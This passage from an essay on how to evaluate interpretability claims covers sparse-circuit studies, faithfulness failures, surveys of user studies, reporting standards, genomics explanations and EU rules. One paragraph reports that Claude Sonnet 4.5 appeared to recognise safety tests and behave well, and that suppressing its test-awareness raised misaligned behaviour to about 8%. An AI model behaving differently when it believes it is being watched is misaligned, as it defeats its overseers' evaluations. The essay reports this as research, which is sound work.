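3. They stopped at a fixed loss, usually 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of roughly 86%.
4. They counted the edges, meaning the nonzero weights that connect the remaining nodes.

They did the same with ordinary "dense" models that had a similar loss on Python code in general. At any given loss on the tasks, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than the dense models' circuits.

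Gao and colleagues also tested whether each circuit was sufficient and necessary for its task. The model could still do the task when they froze everything outside the circuit, but it performed far worse when they froze only the circuit, even though the circuit was a tiny part of the network.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another indicates whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string. The circuit for nested lists estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. This mechanism suggested that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

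### How far matching answers the easy-task objection

Closing a quotation mark is just as easy for the dense models, yet their circuits are larger, so the ease of the tasks can't be the whole explanation for the sparse models' small circuits. The models compared also have the same general loss, so the sparse circuits aren't small only because the sparse models are worse. The botanist's study had no such contrast between models, because every model yielded the same rule.

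The comparison answers only part of the objection, because it shows that sparse models have smaller circuits on easy tasks. The advantage could shrink on tasks that require many interacting steps. The three circuits that the researchers explained were also chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day to work through. Gao and colleagues say that it is uncertain whether the method will work beyond small models and simple tasks, and that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

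A circuit's measured size also depends on whether weights or nodes are counted. A model with few weights will have few connections between almost any set of nodes, so counting weights can be misleading. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from trained image classifiers and compared circuits that reproduced their models' decisions equally well. The pruned models' circuits contained about a third and a ninth as many weights as the original model's, respectively, but slightly more nodes. The original's circuit included 15% of the network's nodes, and the pruned models' circuits included 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points more. Zhang also gave an unpruned model the same extra training as the pruned ones, and that alone changed several other measures of interpretability about as much as pruning did.

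Zhang removed weights after training, while Gao and colleagues trained sparse models from the start, so Zhang's result doesn't refute theirs. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* replicated the OpenAI work but counted nodes instead of edges. The sparse models still had smaller circuits than the dense one on two simple pronoun tasks, which suggests that their advantage doesn't come only from counting edges. On a third task, deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the difference was smaller.

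### Small circuits that the model doesn't use

More seriously, the replication found that the search can produce circuits that differ from what the model does. It used a made-up nonsense task in which the model has to follow a phrase about a man with "is" and one about a woman with "when". The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, while the real task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10. It is reassuring that the nonsense task needed more nodes, but training had given the model no reason to learn that task at all.

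In another test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". The search for circuits used only sentences with one male and one female name. A circuit can get these right either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The two methods give different answers when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of such sentences, so it must mostly have matched the first name. But 100 runs of the search produced 77 circuits with a low enough loss, and many of these used the other method, so they were wrong on almost every same-gender sentence.

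The replication found nodes whose activations had one meaning in the full model and another in the circuit. Gao and colleagues' check in both directions might not catch this, because the model can need a circuit's nodes, so that freezing them ruins its performance, even if the circuit uses them differently once everything else is frozen.

The author set deleted nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues at OpenAI set them to their average values. Using zeros usually gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful, so the OpenAI circuits could be better than the author's. The author blames the circuit search and doesn't conclude that sparse training is a bad idea. Gao and colleagues had already written that their circuits fail stricter tests of faithfulness.

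The researchers also admit that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a post about the work by one of them, calls this a "terrible cost" that they accept because the circuits are so clean. To learn about existing models, they trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with layers that translate between the two sets of activations. In two examples, changing a node in the sparse model and translating the change moved the dense model's answer in the expected direction.

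### Tests that don't need a circuit

Later studies avoid the search by testing individual parts of a network. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights. They removed a weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short program describing those places. They then removed the weight everywhere except in the places the program selected. If the description is good, keeping the weight only in those places should recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and keeping it only in the other places should recover at most 25%. The description may cover no more than half of the text.

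| Model | Passes on the text used to write the description | Passes reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The two models trained on stories are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. The sparse model's score is 1.6 times the dense model's on the original text and over six times on new text. The easier test, on the original text, missed most of the difference because few of the dense model's descriptions that passed it held up reliably on new text.

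Even so, most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models have no reliable short description. The dense models also have very few weights with a large individual effect, which makes their weights harder to test. A dense network may use groups of weights in an understandable way that this method can't detect.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited the activations but not the weights. They trained their model on children's stories, and only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's main block can be active at a time. In an auto-interpretability test where guessing would score 50%, the model's neurons averaged 86.6%, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss and 66.7% for one with the same number of neurons.

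The comparison is well designed because the two dense models rule out differences in model quality and width as explanations for the result. But the active examples favoured texts that strongly activated the neuron. Such examples tend to make prediction easier, as Zimmermann and colleagues found with images. Children's stories may also need few difficult concepts.

A dense model's raw neurons might also be an unfairly weak baseline, because researchers usually analyse dense models with SAEs. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary neurons give descriptions about as sparse as SAE latents. This makes raw neurons a more reasonable baseline, but it also means dense models may be easier to analyse than the designers of sparse models assumed.

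### The comparison that would support the claim

To show that a design makes models understandable, researchers need to compare a model built that way with an ordinary model that is equally accurate on the same task. If the ordinary model is more accurate, they can match the two by using a smaller version of it or stopping its training early. They should separately report how much accuracy the design loses relative to the best ordinary model, since a user may care more about that loss than about the explanation.

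Researchers should also give the ordinary model the same time and computing budget as the model built to be interpretable, and its analysts should be free to choose the best available method. If a team spends a year on its own design and an afternoon running a standard tool on the ordinary model, the comparison partly measures the difference in effort. Both models should be judged by the same measure, too. Nodes in a circuit and leaves in a tree aren't comparable, but researchers can ask people to predict what either model will do on new inputs.

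Finally, the tasks have to get harder until people fail. Suppose researchers run such an experiment on tasks that depend on one, three or six interacting features, with equally accurate models and a balanced set of test cases. These invented results show how often people predict each model correctly:

| Interacting features | Examples only | Ordinary model, best explanation | Interpretable design |
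|---|---|---|---|
| One | 91% | 94% | 95% |
| Three | 64% | 71% | 86% |
| Six | 52% | 54% | 57% |

In the first row, examples alone are almost enough, so the design has little room to help. The second row is good evidence for the design, because people do 15 points better with it on the same task. In the third row, people can barely predict either model. Someone who reported only the first row could truthfully say that people predicted the model built to be interpretable 95% of the time. The full table supports a more useful claim, that the design helps with moderately difficult tasks and that its advantage has almost gone by six features.

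## What should a claim of interpretability have to report?

Hardly any papers report a table like that one, and many that call a method interpretable never test it on people. It is hard to know how many do, because two recent surveys put the share at 0.7% and 11%.

### What papers report now

The lower figure comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They searched Scopus, a database of papers and preprints, and found 18,254 whose title or abstract used a term such as "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning". Of these, 253 also had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract. They reviewed those 253, discarded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the rest had tested their method on people.

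Moshkovitz and colleagues got the higher figure from a study of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. They had a language model answer 20 yes/no questions about what each paper claims to do. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method as their main contribution and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% claimed to run a user study and only 11% claimed to define interpretability or explainability formally.

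The search terms explain part of the gap. Suh and colleagues paired words such as "human" and "user" with words such as "test", "evaluation" and "feedback", but not with "study". Their search would have missed a paper whose abstract had only the phrase "we ran a user study", or one that described its experiment only in the main text. The 0.7% is therefore a lower limit, but they point out that even if they had missed nine out of ten such papers, the true share would be only 7%.

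The surveys also cover different literatures. The Scopus search includes papers from any field, even if they only mention explainable AI in passing, while Moshkovitz and colleagues kept only papers that are mainly about it. When they repeated their analysis on two 2025 conferences on computer vision and language, about 19% of the relevant papers claimed a user study. An earlier survey of 300 papers, cited by Suh and colleagues, found that one in five did.

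The 11% figure is uncertain. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88%). With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. Even an error rate of 12% would be as large as the share of papers that the model credited with a user study. That share stayed between 9% and 11% across six conference meetings, which doesn't rule out a systematic error, because such an error would affect every meeting similarly.

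Many of the user studies were also weak. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues counted, 13 did not say how many people took part. Some studies asked participants only whether they found the method explainable. Others compared the method's explanations with obviously worse ones, such as ones with grammatical errors.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post-hoc explanations. Fifteen said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and eight had not checked or had assumed the explanations were correct. Fifteen nevertheless said the explanations had helped significantly. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) collected automatic measures of explanation quality from 362 publications and sorted them into 41 groups, so the cause is not a shortage of measures. It found no agreement on which to use.

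### Three proposed standards

Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a checklist of five questions for any paper on explainability:

1. Does it define its goal precisely, including who the explanation is for?
2. Could an experiment refute its main claim?
3. Does it test faithfulness in a way that fits the goal?
4. Does it describe a concrete use?
5. Does it test the explanation on people in that use, or on a substitute that others have validated?

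They say that no single paper may satisfy all five, but that earlier work has satisfied each of them separately.

Lee, Liu and colleagues, in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, require claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Their example is a model that translates "the doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and has to choose a gender for the doctor. Suppose every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, and researchers find a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form. The neuron could be detecting doctors, which would be a bias, or men, which would not. Both descriptions fit all the training data, so repeating the analysis on similar sentences can't show which is right. Testing the model on a female doctor can rule one out, because the two descriptions predict different results.

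*Position: Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* (Zhou, Huang and Li, 2026) makes more detailed recommendations for genomics, grouped by the effort they require. Every study should use at least three explanation methods, compare them with random scores, and report results for all test cases instead of a few good ones. Studies with more computing time should also test faithfulness and vary the conditions. Studies with access to a laboratory should run experiments with proper controls.

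The three proposals overlap less than one might expect:

| What a paper should report | Moshkovitz and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Zhou, Huang and Li |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal and the intended user | Yes | No | No |
| A result that would refute the claim | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| A test of faithfulness | Yes | Not separately | Yes |
| Whether the finding holds under other conditions | No | Yes | Yes |
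| Successful predictions of new behaviour | No | Yes | No |
| Random controls | Only as an example | No | Yes |
| Failures as well as successes | No | No | Yes |
| A test with the intended users | Yes | No | No |
| How well a much simpler model does | No | No | No |
| A comparison with an equally accurate ordinary model | No | No | No |

The last two rows matter most for the problem of easy tasks, because the botanist's one-question tree could pass every other test in the table. She could define her goal, find that the tree predicts new flowers, repeat the result and show that other botanists can simulate the tree, all without learning that any model would have given her the same rule.

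Lee and colleagues come close to stating the missing requirement when they discuss natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. On popular datasets for this task, models could often choose the right label after seeing only one of the two sentences. This one-sentence baseline showed that the datasets were easier than they looked, but later work found that models trained on both sentences do not necessarily use the same shortcut.

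### Testing explanations on DNA

Zhou, Huang and Li support their recommendations with an experiment that varies in difficulty. Transcription factors are proteins that help switch genes on or off by binding to short patterns in DNA, called motifs. The researchers used three neural networks to predict whether a given transcription factor binds to a stretch of DNA, and five post-hoc methods to score how much each letter of the DNA mattered to the prediction. They then used a database of known binding sites to check whether the highest-scoring region was the motif.

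They chose five proteins to test different things. For one of the networks, the table gives the overlap between the highest-scoring region and the true motif, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Protein | Why they chose it | Typical overlap |
|---|---|---|
| CTCF | Long, clear motif | Medians above 0.5 |
| MAX | Long, clear motif | Medians of 0.2 to 0.4 |
| GATA1 | Motif of only about six letters | Medians of 0.2 to 0.4, one method near 0 |
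| SP1 | Binds in DNA rich in the letters G and C | Near 0 |
| TBP | Binds in DNA rich in the letters A and T | Near 0 |

If the researchers had tested only CTCF, all five methods would have looked reasonable. Even on the harder proteins, they could easily find individual sequences where an explanation lined up perfectly with the motif. A paper that showed only three of those sequences would have made the method look more reliable than it was, even though each example was accurate.

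The MAX result is the most worrying, because Zhou, Huang and Li included MAX as an easy case in which any valid method must succeed. The SP1 and TBP results are harder to interpret, because the database records where the protein binds, which may not be what the network uses. A network could predict SP1 binding from the overall share of G and C, in which case an explanation that ignored the motif would be faithful. In a separate test, the researchers masked the letters that each method ranked highest. The predictions for SP1 and TBP barely changed, and the researchers concluded that none of the methods reliably finds what drives the predictions. But if the network relies on overall composition, no small group of letters drives its predictions.

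The experiment would also benefit from a baseline that always marks the middle of the sequence. The researchers centred each sequence on the point with the strongest binding signal, where the motif is more likely to be, so this baseline might score well without using a network.

The five methods often disagreed about the same prediction. For any two methods, the rank correlation across all positions averaged at most 0.37. They agreed better on the 20 most important letters, where the best pair had a Jaccard similarity of 0.494. Jaccard similarity is the number of letters on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 20 with that similarity share about 13 letters, although Zhou, Huang and Li describe this as agreement on fewer than half of the positions.

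### Explanations as clinical trials

Zhou, Huang and Li take clinical trials as their model for reporting. In a drug trial, researchers fix the design in advance, include a control group and report harmful effects along with benefits. Reporting on explanations in genomics is very different. They used a language model to extract information from 3,575 papers and found that 86% used only one explanation method. In nearly half, researchers judged explanations by eye, and in under 3% they tested them in a laboratory. Most papers reported one to three successes, typically without saying how many other cases the researchers had examined.

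Zhou, Huang and Li recommend choosing targets for laboratory tests at random from the whole range of importance scores, registering them before the experiment and reporting every result. A researcher who tests only the highest-scoring sites can't learn how often low-scoring sites matter.

Their advice to use three methods is less convincing. They sensibly recommend treating strong disagreement as a warning, but methods can also disagree because they measure different things, such as a feature's influence on the model and its relationship with the outcome. Agreement is weak evidence that the methods are right. Clark and colleagues tested five methods on photographs of cats and dogs, and all five highlighted the watermark whether or not the network had learned to rely on it.

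Preregistration also leaves researchers to choose which analysis to register. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), a preregistered study of circuits, varied defensible analysis choices and found that the evidence changed at a "flip rate" of 0.73. Standardising the most influential choice, the metric, lowered the rate by only 0.14. A team that reports one circuit from one analysis may therefore reach a conclusion that another reasonable team would not. Reporting how much the result changes across such choices would help readers more than reporting the result more precisely.

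### Cost, timing and mathematical guarantees

The most common objection is that experiments with people are slow and expensive, and that a representative group is hard to recruit. Suh and colleagues reply that the datasets used to measure accuracy also took a long time to collect and contain human biases, yet researchers still use them. They also compare explanations to drugs, which companies can't sell based only on simulations and experiments on mice.

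Researchers can reasonably postpone an expensive study with doctors until a method shows promise, but they should still include the quick tests. Fitting the best one-feature rule takes seconds on most tables of data, and comparing an explanation with random scores takes little longer.

Others object that the field is too young for fixed standards. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider two versions of this objection. Some say many current methods are so flawed that researchers should replace them before building theory around them, and others say deep learning succeeded by trying things first and explaining them later. They answer that deep learning had a clear signal of progress in the rising accuracy on shared benchmarks, and that work on explanations has no such signal. This is a good reply to papers that claim to help users, but Moshkovitz and colleagues do not apply their criticism to research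 on a model's internals that aims only at scientific understanding.

Some researchers doubt that every claim of interpretability needs a user study. According to *The Standard Interpretable Model*, only the claim that a person can predict the model needs one. Mathematics can refute some other claims, such as that a model has a certain symmetry, and a controlled benchmark can refute others. The paper argues that once the premises are fixed, a model's degree of interpretability is a formal property that doesn't depend on the user.

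That is true of properties such as the number of leaves in a tree. But counting leaves would not show whether the redundant conditions Siala and colleagues found in trees mislead readers. Zhou, Huang and Li make a similar point about post-hoc methods with mathematical guarantees. For instance, integrated gradients guarantees that its scores add up to the change in the model's prediction, but this does not mean that they pick out the right letters of DNA.

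User studies can't replace tests of faithfulness. Dembinsky and colleagues give the example of a heatmap that highlights an odd part of a photograph of a bird. A person looking at it can't tell whether the network is using the wrong part of the image or the network is fine and the heatmap is wrong.

### Is usefulness the only test that matters?

A more radical view is that researchers should ask whether an explanation helps with a real task, instead of whether it is correct in general. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) judges interpretability by the actions it makes possible. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change of direction by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team in late 2025. The team gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now measures progress on "proxy tasks". These are objective tasks that researchers can attempt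 today, and success on them would be evidence of progress on the problem the researchers care about.

The change came partly from the team's work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). For much of 2024, the team tried to make SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately with few latents. It found better designs but could not say what a lower reconstruction error meant for understanding a model. It then tested SAEs on specific tasks. The team had predicted that a classifier built on a few SAE latents would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. Nanda writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that SAEs were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses about a model, but that simpler tools such as linear probes did better when researchers already knew which concept they were looking for.

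The team's favourite example is Anthropic's testing of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour. The rate was 0%, apparently because the model had recognised the tests. Researchers took the difference between the model's activations on prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user". When they subtracted this difference while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%, a useful result that didn't require anyone to understand the whole network.

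*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as asking the model or training a probe, and designing new ones only after these have failed. None of the three proposed standards includes this requirement. Holte proposed the same idea when he argued that new methods should have to beat a one-feature rule.

However, usefulness supports a narrower claim than understanding does. The Anthropic result shows that subtracting a particular vector changes how the model behaves on particular tests, but not that the vector represents only awareness of being tested. The apartment experiments also showed that people can understand a model without using it better, which a test of usefulness alone would not detect.

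A commenter on the post raised a different worry, that researchers who must justify their work by its uses will miss the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world. But the team leaves room for curiosity. Nanda describes exploring freely for about two weeks, then looking for an objective task to check whether the findings are real. That seems reasonable for a team that wants results soon, but two weeks is very little time to develop a scientific theory.

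### What the law and technical standards require

Official texts refer to interpretability but don't specify how to measure it. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, applies to high-risk systems, such as those that assess people for loans or jobs. Providers must make such a system "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. Deployers are the organisations that use the system.

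The article does not specify a test of whether a deployer can interpret the output, what result would be sufficient, or how much of the model the deployer has to understand. A bank might know that a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of repayment without knowing why an applicant received that score.

Article 13 does not apply yet. In July, the EU postponed it from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. Other high-risk systems have until 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay partly to late technical standards, which are meant to help providers comply.

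The technical specification TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025), from the two main international standards bodies, lists what users, auditors, regulators, people affected by a decision and other groups might want from an explanation. It has about 25 pages on methods of explanation and about two on evaluating the part of a system that produces explanations. Companies can choose whether to follow the specification, which covers approaches and methods that "can be used" to meet these groups' objectives. A company that picked a method from it would still have to show that the method worked on its own model.

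### Auditing one claim

An invented paper about a network that diagnoses an infection shows what better reporting would involve. Its abstract reads: "Our network is interpretable and achieves 97% accuracy on 120 patients using four features." An extra layer in the network gives each feature an importance score, and the paper shows the scores for three patients.

A paper that reports 97% should first give the counts behind it. With 116 correct out of 120 patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 92% to 99%. With 29 out of 30 in a test set, it runs from about 83% to almost 100%. If the 116 include patients used in training, the figure is weak evidence of how well the network performs on new ones.

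Researchers should also report how they chose the four features. If they fixed the features in advance, luck is not a serious worry, because by Cover's formula the chance that a linear model could perfectly separate 120 randomly labelled patients with four features is less than 1 in 10²⁸. If they picked the best four of 5,000 measurements using all 120 patients, that calculation no longer applies, and they need to test the model on new patients.

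Neither answer shows that the network is interpretable. The table lists what else the authors could add, roughly from least to most effort, and what they could write if the result was favourable.

| Addition | Wording it would support |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on patients who played no part in training or choosing features | "The network correctly diagnosed 29 of 30 new patients." |
| The majority guess and the best one-feature rule, to show the headroom | "This diagnosis needs more than one measurement." |
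| Importance scores from networks trained on shuffled diagnoses | "The scores depend on what the network learned about the infection." |
| Scores for every test patient, from several training runs | "These scores are typical of the method." |
| Changes to high-scoring and low-scoring features | "The scores predict which changes affect the network's answer." |
| A test in which doctors predict the network's answers, with a control group that sees the same cases without scores | "The scores help doctors predict this network." |
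| The same test on an equally accurate ordinary network with the best available explanation | "The extra layer makes this network easier to predict than an ordinary one." |
| The matched comparison on several harder diagnoses | "The layer helps doctors predict networks on diagnoses of these kinds." |
| A trial in which doctors diagnose patients with and without the scores | "The scores help doctors diagnose this infection." |

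A good result in one row does not make up for a missing result in another. Doctors might predict the network's output very well because one blood marker decides almost every case, and only the result in the second row would show this. Researchers should also state before each test what result would make them withdraw the claim.

Suppose they run the easier tests and one study with doctors. Always guessing "no infection" gives 60% accuracy, and a cut-off on one blood marker gives 95%. The network gets only two more of the 120 patients right than the cut-off does. Doctors who see the importance scores correctly predict 91% of the network's answers, compared with 90% for doctors who see only the cases and answers.

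The abstract could then read: "One blood marker correctly diagnoses 95% of these patients. A network with four features diagnoses 97%, and doctors can predict most of its answers without an explanation." A hospital would find this more useful than the original abstract, because it might be able to drop the network and three of the measurements. But these results would not be evidence that the extra layer makes networks interpretable. That evidence would have to come from a diagnosis that can't be made from any single measurement.
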